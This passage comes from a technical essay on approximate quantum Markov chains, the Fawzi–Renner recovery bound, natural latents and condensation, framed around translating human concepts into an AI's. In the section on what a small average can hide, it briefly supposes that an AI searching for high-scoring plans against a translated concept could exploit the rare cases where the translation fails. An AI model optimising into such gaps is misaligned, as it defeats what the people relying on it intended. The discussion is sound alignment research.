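X is the state of B, possibly as part of a larger system, and ⊗ 1_C extends the matrix to include C. If all the matrices are diagonal, the map multiplies by P(b,c) and divides by P(b), which is the classical rule of drawing C from P(c|b).

Hayden, Jozsa, Petz and Winter found the block structure in 2004. In symbols,

ρ_ABC = ⊕_j q_j ρ_(A L_j) ⊗ ρ_(R_j C),

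where j labels the block, q_j is its probability, and L_j and R_j are the left and right parts of B. An observer can read j from B without disturbing the state. Once j is known, A and C are independent, so the joint state of A and C is separable. B itself can be entangled with both. For example, B might consist of two qubits, one entangled with A and the other with C. If C is lost, one can throw away the second qubit and prepare a fresh entangled pair to replace it and C.

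Discarding C from a Markov chain and then rebuilding it leaves the state unchanged. As Salzmann, Bergh and Datta explain in *Robustness of Fixed Points of Quantum Channels* (2024), the proof that such a state has a block structure combines this fact with a theorem by Koashi and Imoto, who showed that if one operation leaves several states unchanged, those states share a block structure.

### States far from every Markov chain

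In the classical case, the smallest divergence from a distribution to any Markov chain equals I(A;C|B). For quantum states, the corresponding divergence is the relative entropy, D(ρ||σ) = tr ρ(log₂ ρ − log₂ σ), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Ibinson and colleagues prove that the smallest relative entropy from a quantum state to a Markov chain is at least I(A;C|B), and give examples in which it is much larger.

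In one example, A, B and C are single qubits. A and C are almost entirely in level 0, with a small amplitude, x or −x, for level 1. B records the sign, and the whole system is in an equal superposition of the two cases. At x = 0.001, I(A;C|B) is about 2.0 millionths of a bit, but the relative entropy to any Markov chain is at least 21 millionths. The ratio grows like log₂(1/x) as x shrinks, so even for three qubits, no constant multiple of I(A;C|B) bounds the relative entropy to the nearest Markov chain from above. In a second example, where A and C have d levels each, I(A;C|B) is less than 1 bit for every d, but the relative entropy to any Markov chain is at least log₂ d.

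In the three-qubit example, both quantities still go to zero together. In the second example, I(A;C|B) does not become small. A more damaging example would have a tiny I(A;C|B) and a large trace distance to every Markov chain. *Entanglement of the Antisymmetric State* (Christandl, Schuch and Winter, 2009) contains the calculation behind such an example.

The construction uses k particles with d levels each. A state vector is antisymmetric if swapping any two particles flips its sign, as in |01⟩ − |10⟩ for two qubits. Each choice of k different levels gives one independent antisymmetric vector, so the antisymmetric vectors form a space of dimension C(d,k), or "d choose k". The particles are in the uniform mixture over this space. The non-zero eigenvalues of this state are all equal, so its entropy is log₂ C(d,k). Removing a particle leaves the uniform antisymmetric mixture of k − 1 particles.

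Let A be one particle, C another, and B the remaining k − 2. Then

I(A;C|B) = 2 log₂ C(d,k−1) − log₂ C(d,k−2) − log₂ C(d,k).

If d is even and k = d/2 + 1, this simplifies to 2 log₂((d+2)/d), or about 5.8/d bits for large d. When d = 1000, it is about 0.0058 bits.

Every quantum Markov chain is nevertheless at a trace distance of at least 1/2 from this state, for every d. Huang, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Lifting the mixed to the pure*, give a short proof based on a single test that asks whether A and C are antisymmetric:

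1. The true state always passes, because any two of its particles are antisymmetric.
2. Two independent particles in pure states a and c pass with probability (1 − s)/2, where s is the squared overlap of a and c. This is at most 1/2.
3. In a Markov chain, A and C are separable, so their state is a mixture of such independent pairs and also passes at most half the time.

The same test shows that the relative entropy of the true state to any Markov chain is at least 1 bit, because an outcome that is certain under the true state has probability at most 1/2 under the chain. A and C are also substantially entangled. Christandl, Schuch and Winter show that producing many copies of the joint state of A and C takes at least 0.415 perfectly entangled qubit pairs per copy, however large d is.

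The classical proof fails for quantum states because it rebuilds C by reading B. Reading a classical variable does not change it, so the rebuilt triple is automatically a Markov chain. A quantum operation usually cannot extract information from B without disturbing it, so it has to produce a new B along with C, and Fawzi and Renner point out that the result need not be a Markov chain. The classical proof also turns the logarithm of a product into a sum of logarithms, which is not valid in general for matrices that do not commute (their product depends on their order).

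Huang and colleagues show that if ρ_AB and ρ_BC commute, then, as in the classical case, the output of the Petz map is an exact Markov chain, and the relative entropy from the true state to that output is I(A;C|B). This result covers classical distributions and some entangled states, such as those in many error-correcting codes under simple noise.

For a fixed number of levels, compactness still ensures that the distance to the nearest Markov chain goes to zero as I(A;C|B) does. Salzmann and colleagues prove this, but without an explicit rate. They treat discarding and rebuilding C as an operation that almost preserves the state, then look for a nearby operation that exactly preserves a nearby state. For general operations that leave A alone, they show that the error in this kind of repair has no bound of the form c·dᵇ·εᵃ, where ε is the original error. Any proof of a power-law rate for Markov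 chains would therefore have to use their special structure.

The antisymmetric example does not exclude such a rate, because B is very large. With a thousand levels, B contains 499 particles, and its density matrix has about 2⁹⁹⁵ non-zero eigenvalues. Multiplying I(A;C|B) by the logarithm of that number gives about 5.7 bits, so a bound based on this product would allow the observed distance.

### The recovery bound

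In 2014 Fawzi and Renner proved that a small I(A;C|B) still guarantees a good reconstruction. For every state there is an operation R on B alone such that

I(A;C|B) ≥ −2 log₂ F(ρ_ABC, R(ρ_AB)).

Equivalently, the fidelity is at least 2^(−I/2), where I = I(A;C|B). If I is 0.01 bits, the fidelity is at least 0.9965, and the trace distance between the true and rebuilt states is at most 0.083. The classical bound for 0.01 bits is 0.059, so the quantum bound is larger by a factor of only about √2. The quantum bound does not depend on the number of levels.

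An equal superposition of 000 and 111 on three qubits A, B and C shows that the exponent cannot be improved. Its conditional mutual information is 1 bit, so the bound guarantees a fidelity of at least 0.707. No operation on B can do better, because A and B alone are in an equal classical mixture of 00 and 11, which keeps no trace of the superposition.

The antisymmetric state also attains the bound, and the Petz map suffices for this. All the matrices in the map's formula are multiples of projections onto antisymmetric spaces, so its output is easy to calculate. The output is the true state with probability F² and otherwise a state perfectly distinguishable from it, where F = d/(d+2).

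| Levels d | Conditional mutual information (bits) | Fidelity of reconstruction | Trace distance to reconstruction | Trace distance to nearest Markov chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.526 | 0.833 | 0.306 | at least 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.057 | 0.980 | 0.039 | at least 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.0058 | 0.998 | 0.0040 | at least 0.5 |

With a thousand levels, someone who has lost C can restore the full state to within 0.004 by acting on B, but the restored state is far from every Markov chain.

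Applying R once produces a C, applying it again to the new B produces a second, and so on. If one use changes the state by at most δ in trace distance, then the joint state of A and the k-th C is within kδ of the correct one. As Fawzi and Renner describe, the state of A and C is therefore close to a k-extendible state, meaning one for which some larger state contains k systems, each related to A in the same way as C.

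If B is classical, one can make any number of perfect copies of C by drawing repeatedly from P(c|b). Only separable states are k-extendible for every k, but a state that is k-extendible for a particular large k can still be strongly entangled. For example, the antisymmetric pair state is exactly (d − 1)-extendible, because any two of d particles in the fully antisymmetric state are in the pair state, yet it is at distance 1/2 from every separable state.

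These facts are also relevant to squashed entanglement, a measure of the entanglement between A and C. It is half the infimum of I(A;C|B) over all systems B that one could add. *Faithful Squashed Entanglement* (2010) had already proved that it is positive for every entangled state. For the antisymmetric pair it is positive but at most log₂((d+2)/d), which tends to zero as d grows.

### Two proofs

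Fawzi and Renner prove their bound by studying n independent copies of the state and letting n grow. Nearly all the probability then lies on eigenvalues close to 2^(−nH), where H is the entropy of one copy, so the density matrices are almost flat and easier to compare. Permuting the copies also leaves the problem unchanged, and de Finetti reduction uses this symmetry to replace a complicated joint state of all n systems with n copies of a simpler state. This introduces a factor that grows only polynomially in n. Taking the nth root removes that factor and leaves a bound for a single copy.

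Berta and Tomamichel (2015), in *The Fidelity of Recovery is Multiplicative*, give a shorter proof, which simplifies one by Brandão and colleagues. The proof starts from a communication task called state redistribution. A sender holds C and the system that purifies the joint state of A, B and C. A receiver holds B, and neither acts on A. The sender must transfer C to the receiver while preserving its correlations with everything else.

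1. For many copies, and with unlimited shared entanglement, the task takes I(A;C|B)/2 qubits of communication per copy.
2. Suppose the message gets lost and the receiver decodes random qubits in its place. The squared fidelity of the result falls by at most a factor of 4 for each lost qubit, or 2^(nI) for n copies.
3. The receiver has now rebuilt C using B alone. The best squared fidelity for n copies is therefore at least about 2^(−nI).
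4. The best squared fidelity for n copies is exactly the nth power of the best for one copy. Taking the nth root gives F² ≥ 2^(−I).

The last step is Berta and Tomamichel's main technical result. A joint operation can do at least as well as separate operations on each copy, whose fidelities multiply. To show that it can do no better, they write the best fidelity as the solution of an optimisation problem and use its dual, whose solutions for separate copies also multiply.

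In this argument, conditional mutual information measures how much must still be communicated to the receiver. If B already contains nearly everything the receiver needs, the message is short, and losing it does little damage.

### Explicit and universal recovery maps

The first proofs showed that a good recovery operation exists but gave no usable formula for it, and the operation could depend on the whole state of A, B and C. Sutter and colleagues removed the dependence on A by proving that, for any state of B and C, a single operation satisfies the recovery bound for every system A that might be correlated with them.

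The proof starts with a possibly different operation for each choice of A. Two choices can be combined into a larger A with a label that records which of them is present. The state of B and C stays the same, so the original theorem provides an operation for the combined system, and its performance there is the average of its performances in the two cases. Repeating this with suitable weights, and using the compactness of the set of operations, gives one operation that works for every choice of A. Van Rooyen's minimax argument for statistical experiments similarly combined many rules into one.

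Sutter and colleagues also describe an application that needs universality. Under one definition, a material has topological order if several of its states look the same on every small region but a measurement of the whole material distinguishes them perfectly. Let A, B and C together form a closed loop around such a material, with AB and BC small enough that all the states agree on them. The universal operation then has the same input for every state, so it gives the same output. That output can be close to at most one of the states, because they are perfectly distinguishable. Recovery therefore fails for all the others, and their I(A;C|B) exceeds a fixed positive number.

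Junge, Renner, Sutter, Wilde and Winter then found an explicit universal map, the rotated Petz map:

R(X) = ∫ β(t) ρ_BC^((1+it)/2) (ρ_B^(−(1+it)/2) X ρ_B^(−(1−it)/2) ⊗ 1_C) ρ_BC^((1−it)/2) dt,

β(t) = π / (2(cosh(πt) + 1)).

At t = 0, the integrand contains the ordinary Petz map. The imaginary powers turn each eigenvalue into a complex number of absolute value 1, so they rotate the state without changing the probabilities given by ρ_B or ρ_BC. The weights β(t) integrate to 1, with about 92% of the weight between t = −1 and t = 1. If all the matrices commute, the rotations cancel and the map reduces to the classical rule.

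Their theorem also covers approximate sufficiency. Let N be any quantum operation, such as adding noise or discarding part of a system, and let ρ and σ be two possible states. The operation never increases the relative entropy between them, and the loss satisfies

D(ρ||σ) − D(N(ρ)||N(σ)) ≥ −2 log₂ F(ρ, R(N(ρ))).

In this general form, R depends on σ and N but not on ρ. It restores σ exactly, and if the loss is 0.01 bits, it restores ρ with a fidelity of at least 0.9965. As in the classical case, the result for A, B and C is the special case in which N discards C and σ is the state where A is independent of B and C together.

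Since R does not depend on ρ, the same R can be used for a whole family of states. If every state in the family loses at most 0.01 bits relative to the same σ, R restores each of them to within a trace distance of 0.083. This bounds the quantum form of Le Cam's deficiency at the worst value of the unknown parameter, not just on average.

It would be simpler to use the ordinary Petz map, but the known guarantees for it are weaker. Huang and colleagues point out that earlier bounds involved the inverse of the whole density matrix, which is usually exponentially large for a system of many particles. They prove a bound in which the dimension appears only inside a logarithm. If η is the conditional mutual information in natural units (0.693 times its value in bits) and m is the smaller of the numbers of levels of A and C, their argument limits the trace distance to

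(√η/π) (2 + √(2 ln(16m/η))).

At 0.01 bits, this bound is 0.16 if the smaller system is one qubit and 0.38 if it has 100 qubits. For 1,000 qubits the bound exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. The bound for the rotated map is 0.083 in all three cases.

### Limits of recovery

Fidelity is a weaker measure of error than relative entropy, so it is natural to ask for a stronger bound. Brandão and colleagues improved the recovery bound to

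I(A;C|B) ≥ D_M(ρ_ABC || R(ρ_AB)),

where D_M is the measured relative entropy. It is the largest KL divergence between the outcome distributions that any single measurement gives for the two states. Sutter and colleagues prove this version for a universal map when B and C have finitely many levels.

The full quantum relative entropy can be larger than the measured relative entropy D_M, because there may be no single measurement that captures all the difference between two states. The two quantities are equal for classical distributions. In 2017 Hamza Fawzi and Omar Fawzi found numerical counterexamples to the bound with the full relative entropy in place of D_M. In these examples, even the best operation on B leaves a relative entropy greater than I(A;C|B).

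Conversely, a small reconstruction error gives an upper bound on the conditional mutual information. If the error is measured in trace distance, the bound involves the logarithm of the number of levels of A, as in the classical case. Fawzi and Renner explain that some such factor is unavoidable, since trace distance is at most 1, while I(A;C|B) can be as large as twice that logarithm.

Measuring the error as a relative entropy removes the problem for a classical reconstruction that leaves B unchanged, but a quantum reconstruction usually has to change B. Sutter and Renner proved that, in this case, the relative entropy from the true state to the reconstruction is at least I(A;C|B) minus a correction for how much the operation disturbs B. The bound has no explicit dimension factor, but the correction can grow with the size of the system. In Sutter's classical example, where the operation overwrites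 B and each variable has 1,000 bits, the correction must be at least about 246 bits.

### Thermal states and noisy quantum memories

Approximate quantum Markov chains occur in physical systems at a fixed temperature. In a classical system whose energy is a sum of terms that each involve only neighbouring particles, the thermal distribution is a Markov network, so regions A and C are exactly independent given any region B that separates them. In a quantum system, the terms of the energy may not commute, and the conditional independence is usually only approximate.

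*Clustering of conditional mutual information and quantum Markov structure at arbitrary temperatures* (2024) studies how I(A;C|B) shrinks as A and C move apart. Half of I(A;C|B) is an upper bound on the squashed entanglement between A and C, so if I(A;C|B) shrinks exponentially, the squashed entanglement does too. Chen and Rouzé proved in 2025 that thermal states have a local Markov property at every temperature if each particle interacts with a limited number of others. If noise damages a small region, an operation on that region and its surroundings can approximately repair the damage, and the error falls rapidly with the width of the surroundings. They build this operation from a process that imitates how a system returns to thermal equilibrium.

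Huang and colleagues use local repair to classify the phases of noisy quantum materials. Two states are in the same phase if a fixed number of layers of local operations turns one into the other, and a local operation can undo each step. The trace-distance errors of the repairs add up. For a million operations and a total error of 0.01, each repair must be accurate to 10⁻⁸, which requires a conditional mutual information of about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ bits. If the conditional mutual information starts at 1 bit and halves with each extra layer of particles in B, 53 layers of particles are enough.

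One example is the toric code, a quantum memory on a square lattice, in which each qubit suffers a bit flip with probability p. Conditional mutual information falls quickly with distance except at a critical noise level of about 0.109, where error correction also stops working. Local repairs connect states on the same side of this threshold but not states on opposite sides. The relevant matrices commute in this example, so the states also have exact Markov chains nearby. The matrices do not commute in a second example, a Chern insulator (a material that conducts along its edges). Its conditional mutual information still falls exponentially with distance at all nine noise levels tested, from 0.1 to 0.9, so the recovery bound guarantees local repair without requiring an exact Markov chain nearby.

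### What alignment theory can take from the quantum case

Wentworth and Lorell's theorems about natural latents concern ordinary probability distributions, and their proofs do not use the quantum bounds. The classical identities are simpler and slightly stronger for that purpose. But a lesson from the quantum case still applies. A theorem can fail under small errors if it guarantees a nearby system with an exact structure, but still hold if it guarantees only that some operation works approximately.

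The card game with occasional slips is a classical case of the same choice. The cards have no exact common part, but Bob can still guess the colour of Alice's card 99% of the time. An approximate translation like this may be enough for an argument about translating a human's concepts into an AI's.

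## Natural latents: when one agent's concept is a function of another's

Bob uses what he knows to guess the colour of Alice's card. Wentworth and Lorell ask when a similar translation must exist between two agents' models of the world. The agents observe the same things and predict them equally well, but explain them with different hidden variables. When can one agent be sure that its own hidden variable is a function of the other's, without knowing what the other's is?

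### Two models of the same observations

*A visual guide to natural latents* uses a field of sunflowers and tulips as an example. The sunflowers are tall and yellow and the tulips are short and red, so height and colour are correlated. A hidden variable for species explains the correlation, because within one species colour gives no information about height. Someone who had never heard of tulips might invent two categories with slightly different boundaries and predict just as well. As the philosopher W. V. O. Quine stressed, models with very different internal structures can make identical predictions, so the match we would expect between their categories and ours needs some further condition.

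Two agents, Alice and Bob, each model both observables, X₁ and X₂, unlike in the card game. Alice explains them with a latent variable Λ_A and Bob with Λ_B. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the two models give X₁ and X₂ the same joint distribution, and that each latent fully explains how the observables depend on each other. Alice wants H(Λ_A|Λ_B) to be zero, or at least small, for every latent Bob might use.

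### Mediation and redundancy

The guarantee depends on how close a latent Λ comes to being both a mediator and a redund, the two conditions introduced in the discussion of Wyner's common information. That discussion used the stochastic redundancy condition. The deterministic version requires each observable alone to determine Λ.

| Condition | Exact form | Approximate form |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | I(X₁;X₂\|Λ) = 0 | I(X₁;X₂\|Λ) ≤ ε |
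| Stochastic redundancy | I(Λ;X₂\|X₁) = I(Λ;X₁\|X₂) = 0 | Both at most ε |
| Deterministic redundancy | H(Λ\|X₁) = H(Λ\|X₂) = 0 | Both at most ε |

Deterministic redundancy implies stochastic redundancy, because X₂ can remove at most the uncertainty about Λ that X₁ leaves. The converse fails. If Λ is a species label with an unrelated coin flip attached, it still satisfies stochastic redundancy, but no flower determines the result of the flip.

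A latent that satisfies mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. An exact deterministic one exists only if X₁ and X₂ are independent given their Gács–Körner common part, in which case the common part is the natural latent. A little noise usually destroys this exact latent, so the approximate forms matter most in practice. In the card game with slips, the colour of Alice's card is a natural latent to within 0.081 bits.

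### A mediator determines a redund

Suppose Λ is any mediator and Λ′ is any deterministic redund. Then

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₁) + H(Λ′|X₂).

If Λ explains all the dependence between X₁ and X₂, then anything that can be read off either of them must already be in Λ. The proof uses the chain rule twice:

1. H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₁,Λ). The last term is at most H(Λ′|X₁), since knowing more never increases average uncertainty.
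2. I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) is at most I(Λ′X₂;X₁|Λ), which equals I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + I(Λ′;X₁|X₂,Λ).
3. I(Λ′;X₁|X₂,Λ) is at most H(Λ′|X₂), because X₁ cannot provide more information about Λ′ than is missing.

*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* gives the same proof with graphs. Its main tool is the "Dangly Bit Lemma", under which attaching a copy of Y to any node X of a graph adds H(Y|X) to the error bound. The proof starts with the graph X₁ ← Λ → X₂ and attaches one copy of Λ′ to X₁ and another to X₂. Dropping X₁ and X₂ leaves Λ′ ← Λ → Λ′. The error of that graph is exactly H(Λ′|Λ), since two copies of a variable can be independent given Λ only if Λ determines them.

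The bound is linear and dimension-free, and it holds for distributions with zero probabilities. None of its three coefficients can be smaller than 1. If X₁, X₂ and Λ′ are the same coin flip and Λ is constant, the left side and the mediation error are both 1 bit, while both redundancy errors are zero. Replacing X₂ with a constant leaves the left side at 1 bit, but the mediation error becomes zero and H(Λ′|X₂) becomes 1 bit.

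The right-hand side depends only on how each latent relates to the observables. Alice therefore doesn't need to know how her latent relates to Bob's, which neither model specifies.

### What Alice can guarantee

If Λ_A is natural with errors of at most ε and Bob's latent mediates exactly, the theorem gives H(Λ_A|Λ_B) ≤ 2ε. Wentworth and Lorell call this minimality, because every other mediator must contain nearly all the information in Λ_A. The theorem also gives maximality, meaning that Λ_A nearly determines every redund, because Λ_A is a mediator. If two natural latents both have errors of at most ε, each has at most 3ε bits of entropy given the other, so natural latents are approximately unique.

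In the card game with slips, Alice can use the colour of her own card as her latent. By the theorem, the uncertainty about that colour given Bob's latent is at most 0.081 bits. If Bob's latent is the hidden coin that attains Wyner's common information, the actual uncertainty is 0.046 bits.

Naturality is also necessary. X₁ and X₂ are each always a mediator, because conditioning on either one makes the two independent. Bob might use either as his latent, so a guarantee that his latent leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about Alice's, whichever mediator he chooses, requires H(Λ_A|X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ_A|X₂) ≤ ε. Conversely, these two bounds guarantee only that Bob's latent leaves at most 2ε bits. The factor of 2 can't be removed, as the case where X₁ and X₂ are independent with ε bits of entropy each shows. Alice can use the pair (X₁, X₂) as her latent and Bob can use a constant. The pair then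 has ε bits of entropy given either observable, but 2ε given Bob's constant.

If the redund Λ′ is stochastic, and Λ′ and Λ are independent given the observables, the same steps bound I(Λ′;X₁X₂|Λ) by the mediation error plus the two stochastic redundancy errors. When these errors are small, Λ′ adds almost no information about the observables beyond what Λ provides, but Λ may not determine Λ′, which can contain its own noise. Wentworth and Lorell moved to deterministic latents in 2025 because an earlier version of the paper needed this caveat throughout. The next section covers whether a stochastic natural latent always yields a deterministic one.

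### Two batches of coin flips

In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and takes the median of each batch, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. X₁ and X₂ are the two batches, Λ is the bias, and Λ′ is the median of the first batch.

The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. The first batch determines its own median, and the second batch, which usually has the same median, leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. If we allow 0.058 bits for each redundancy condition, the theorem guarantees that the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median. Using each condition's own error, zero for the first batch and 0.058 bits for the second, lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. The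 true value is about 0.041 bits.

Almost all the uncertainty comes from nearly fair coins. A batch of 1,000 flips determines the bias to within about 0.03, and 6% of coins have a bias that close to one half. For those coins, the median is often nearly as unpredictable as a fair coin flip. Across all coins, the two medians differ about 1.8% of the time. The range of biases that leaves the median uncertain shrinks like one over the square root of the batch size, so reducing the error to 0.01 bits would take batches of about 34,000 flips.

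### How small are the errors in practice?

The median is a good redund but a poor mediator, because 2.94 of the 3.88 bits that the batches share remain once the median is known. Carol could instead divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins and use the bin that contains the first batch's fraction of heads. The first batch always determines this latent, whose other two errors are as follows.

| Latent | Uncertainty left by the second batch (bits) | Dependence left between batches (bits) |
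|---|---|---|
| Median (2 bins) | 0.058 | 2.94 |
| 10 bins | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| 20 bins | 0.89 | 0.45 |

Narrower bins mediate better, but they also put more coins near a boundary, where the two batches disagree about the bin. With equal bins and large batches, the two errors add up to at least about 1.25 bits. More flips don't lower this minimum, because the batches then share finer detail about the bias, which only narrower bins can capture.

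The exact bias has a similar problem. It mediates perfectly, but either batch alone gives half a bit less information about it than both together. Doubling the data shrinks the error in the estimate of the bias by a factor of √2, which adds half a bit whether the batches contain a thousand flips or a million. Adding noise to the bias as large as the error in one batch's estimate makes the mediation error and both stochastic redundancy errors about 0.21 bits each, and more flips do not reduce these errors either.

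Wentworth and Lorell also use the bias of a die as an example. Their error bound grows with the number of observables, so they suggest treating 1,000 rolls as two observables of 500 rolls each and expect a much tighter bound. That avoids the growth, but a six-sided die has five free probabilities, and each adds half a bit, so the stochastic redundancy error for each half is still about 2.5 bits. The temperature of a gas, estimated from two equal regions, has the same half-bit error as the coin. These errors shrink slowly relative to the shared information as the amount of data grows. For the coin, half a bit is 13% of the information shared by two batches of a thousand flips each, and 6% for two batches of a million each.

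The errors are much smaller for categories. Suppose the coin comes from a bag in which half the coins land heads 30% of the time and the rest 70%. The flips are exactly independent given the type of coin, and a batch of 100 flips leaves at most 0.0001 bits of uncertainty about the type. This error falls exponentially as the batches grow. The guarantee is therefore strongest for concepts like "sunflower" and "tulip", where the cases are well separated, and much weaker for quantities that vary continuously.

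### What a small average can hide

When the conditional entropy H(Λ_A|Λ_B) is low, some function of Λ_B usually equals Λ_A, although *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* cautions that this may or may not follow. A variable whose most likely value has probability m has an entropy of at least 2(1 − m) bits. Averaging this bound over the values of Λ_B shows that the best guess at Λ_A is wrong with probability at most half of H(Λ_A|Λ_B). If the entropy is 0.01 bits, the guess is right at least 99.5% of the time. In Carol's case, the bound on disagreement is 2.9%, and the actual disagreement is 1.8%.

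In the remaining cases, Bob's latent may give no information about Λ_A. For example, suppose Λ_A is a 1,000-bit description that Bob's latent determines completely except once in 100,000 times, when it gives no information. The average entropy of Λ_A given Bob's latent is still only 0.01 bits. More generally, if Bob's latent shows that a situation with probability p has occurred, the entropy of Λ_A in that situation is at most ε/p, where ε is the overall average. For ε = 0.01 and p = 0.001, this bound is 10 bits, which guarantees nothing for a concept with fewer than about a thousand values.

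The theorem's guarantee is an average over the distribution that both agents predicted, so a translation of a human concept into an AI's can still fail in rare cases. An AI that searches for plans that score highly on the translated concept could end up in those cases, because choosing actions changes the distribution.

### When the predictions differ slightly

The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob make identical predictions, which *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* raises as a potential weakness. The following bound is derived from the log d penalty for starting from total variation and is not a result of Wentworth and Lorell's.

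Suppose Alice's and Bob's distributions of (X₁, X₂) are within total variation distance δ of each other, and Λ_A has M possible values. We can compare the latents by applying Alice's rule for computing Λ_A from the observables to Bob's distribution. The central theorem then holds with Bob's mediation error, but the redundancy errors of Λ_A may be larger than under Alice's distribution.

The two distributions have a fraction 1 − δ of their probability in common. Learning whether an outcome comes from the common part removes at most h(δ) bits of uncertainty. Within the common part, Alice's original error still limits the uncertainty, and outside it the uncertainty is at most log₂ M bits. Each redundancy error therefore grows by at most δ log₂ M + h(δ), so

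H(Λ_A|Λ_B) ≤ (the three original errors) + 2δ log₂ M + 2h(δ).

For δ = 0.01, the extra terms come to:

| Values of Alice's latent | Extra error (bits) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.18 |
| 1,024 | 0.36 |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 2.2 |
| 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 20.2 |

The bound's constant now depends on dimension, and no better argument could remove that dependence. Suppose Alice expects X₁ and X₂ to be the same random 1,000-bit string, which is then her natural latent. Bob agrees, except that with probability 0.01 he expects two unrelated strings. His latent is the shared string when there is one and a blank otherwise. It mediates exactly between X₁ and X₂, but it leaves 10 bits of uncertainty about X₁, and so about Alice's latent. For a yes-or-no concept, the same disagreement would leave very little uncertainty.

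Measuring agreement by KL divergence can be much worse, because a divergence that is small relative to the size of the system can still allow completely different predictions. Suppose the strings have a million bits, and Bob puts weight 2⁻⁵⁰ on Alice's distribution and the rest on the strings being unrelated. The divergence from Alice's distribution to Bob's is then at most 50 bits. But a constant is a natural latent for Bob to within about a billionth of a bit, and it gives no information about Alice's million-bit latent.

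If Bob gave Alice's picture the same weight as his own, a constant would leave about half a million bits of dependence unexplained. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* proves that if a latent stays natural when the weights of a mixture change, it is also natural for each distribution in the mixture.

### Condensation: many concepts at once

A natural latent is a single variable shared by all the observables, but most models of the world contain many concepts, each relevant to only some observations. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, covers this case.

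*Condensation* explains it with the example of an information desk. The clerks keep notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks one or more questions, and a clerk fetches every notebook that has any of those tags. The only aim is to fetch as little text as possible. Material needed for several questions should therefore go in a notebook with all their tags, since the clerk would otherwise sometimes fetch it twice, while material needed for only one question should stay out of the shared notebooks.

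In the mathematical version, the questions are given variables X₁, …, Xₙ and the notebooks are latents Y_J, where J is the set of given variables to which the latent contributes. The latents that contribute to a variable must together determine it. The simple score for a set S of questions adds up the entropies of all latents whose J overlaps S. The conditioned score lets a clerk use general notebooks to decode more specific ones:

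score(S) = Σ H(Y_J | all Y_K with K strictly containing J), summed over every J that overlaps S.

This is never less than H(X_S), the joint entropy of the answers. A condensation is perfect if the two are equal for every S.

*Elementary condensation* has a four-bit example. A coin flip picks a topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then one of two from that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". Any two words together contain 3 bits of information. Storing each word separately means reading 4 bits to answer a question about two words, because both stored words include the topic. Storing the topic once, tagged with all three words, and one further bit for each word reduces this to exactly 3. If the topic is tagged with only the second and third words, a question about the first two again requires reading 4 bits, since the first word then needs its own copy of the topic.

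For two observables, the excess score matches the errors of a natural latent. If Λ is tagged with both observables, and X₁ and X₂ are stored under their own tags, the score for a question about X₁ alone exceeds the minimum by H(Λ|X₁). For a question about both, the excess is I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + H(Λ|X₁X₂). A natural latent with errors of at most ε therefore gives a condensation with an excess of at most 2ε. *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* proves this for any number of observables.

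It also proves results in the other direction. Together, all the latents that contribute to more than one observable form a weak natural latent, which can be recovered from all but one of the observables. This is an ordinary natural latent if almost all the shared information is at the top level, with no smaller groups of observables sharing information of their own.

### When two condensations agree

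Eisenstat's exact theorem compares two perfect condensations of the same variables. For each set J, the latent Y_J and all the latents above it (those whose tags include all of J) are together a function of the corresponding latents in the other condensation, and vice versa. The individual latents need not match, since two people may divide the same information differently between levels. With only one shared latent, the theorem reduces to the uniqueness of exact natural latents.

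A perfect score requires every latent to be a function of each observable it contributes to, and the latents to form a Bayesian network with arrows running from larger sets of tags to smaller ones. These conditions are deterministic redundancy and mediation, applied at every level. Some data cannot meet them even approximately. For example, if X₁ and X₂ are independent coin flips and X₃ records whether they differ, no two of the variables share any information. Storing all three separately therefore takes 3 bits, although together they contain only 2 bits of information.

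In the approximate theorem, information about a concept may leak into its neighbours. To handle this, as Eisenstat describes in *Research directions in condensation*, one matches a group of latents with a somewhat larger group in the other condensation, rather than with its exact counterpart, and bounds the remaining uncertainty. The bound is a sum of conditional entropies and conditional mutual informations, with terms for each latent that one has to leave out of the larger group. As in the theorem for a single mediator, the errors are measured in bits and add up, but the number of terms can grow with the number of concepts.

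To make the bound easier to use, Eisenstat defines an almost perfect condensation. It has a limited number of latents, any large enough subset of the relevant observables nearly determines each latent, and the latents nearly satisfy the required independences. *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* connects this definition to the conditioned score by splitting the excess into two non-negative parts. One is the dependence among the latents that their hierarchy does not explain, and the other is the uncertainty about the latents once the observables are known. A small excess therefore implies small errors in both the independences and the reconstruction. The converse needs a stronger reconstruction condition, and its bound on the excess can be nearly 2N times the original error for N latents.

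Latents may not match one-to-one even for simple data. Eisenstat's example is a random walk in which each step is up or down with equal probability. One scheme records the walk's position near the middle, then near the middle of each half, and so on. Each recorded position makes the walk before it independent of the walk after it, so the scheme satisfies its independences exactly wherever the cut points are. But different cut points give different latents. A position in one scheme has no single counterpart in another, though a few of the other scheme's positions nearly determine it. Eisenstat expects similar behaviour in models of magnets near their critical temperature, which have structure at every scale, and leaves the analysis open.

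There is little evidence yet on how well learned models meet these conditions. *Elementary condensation* reports a comparison of methods for extracting concepts from small language models, including GPT-2 small. Sparse autoencoders, which look for features that are rarely active, came 86% of the way to the ideal score on artificial data built from rare yes-or-no concepts. Principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation, scored better than sparse autoencoders when the shared concept was which of 50 words had appeared earlier. The study did not check whether two well-scoring representations contain the same concepts, as the theorem predicts. *Elementary condensation* suggests testing this by training two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points and comparing what they find.

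## Replacing a noisy latent variable by a deterministic one

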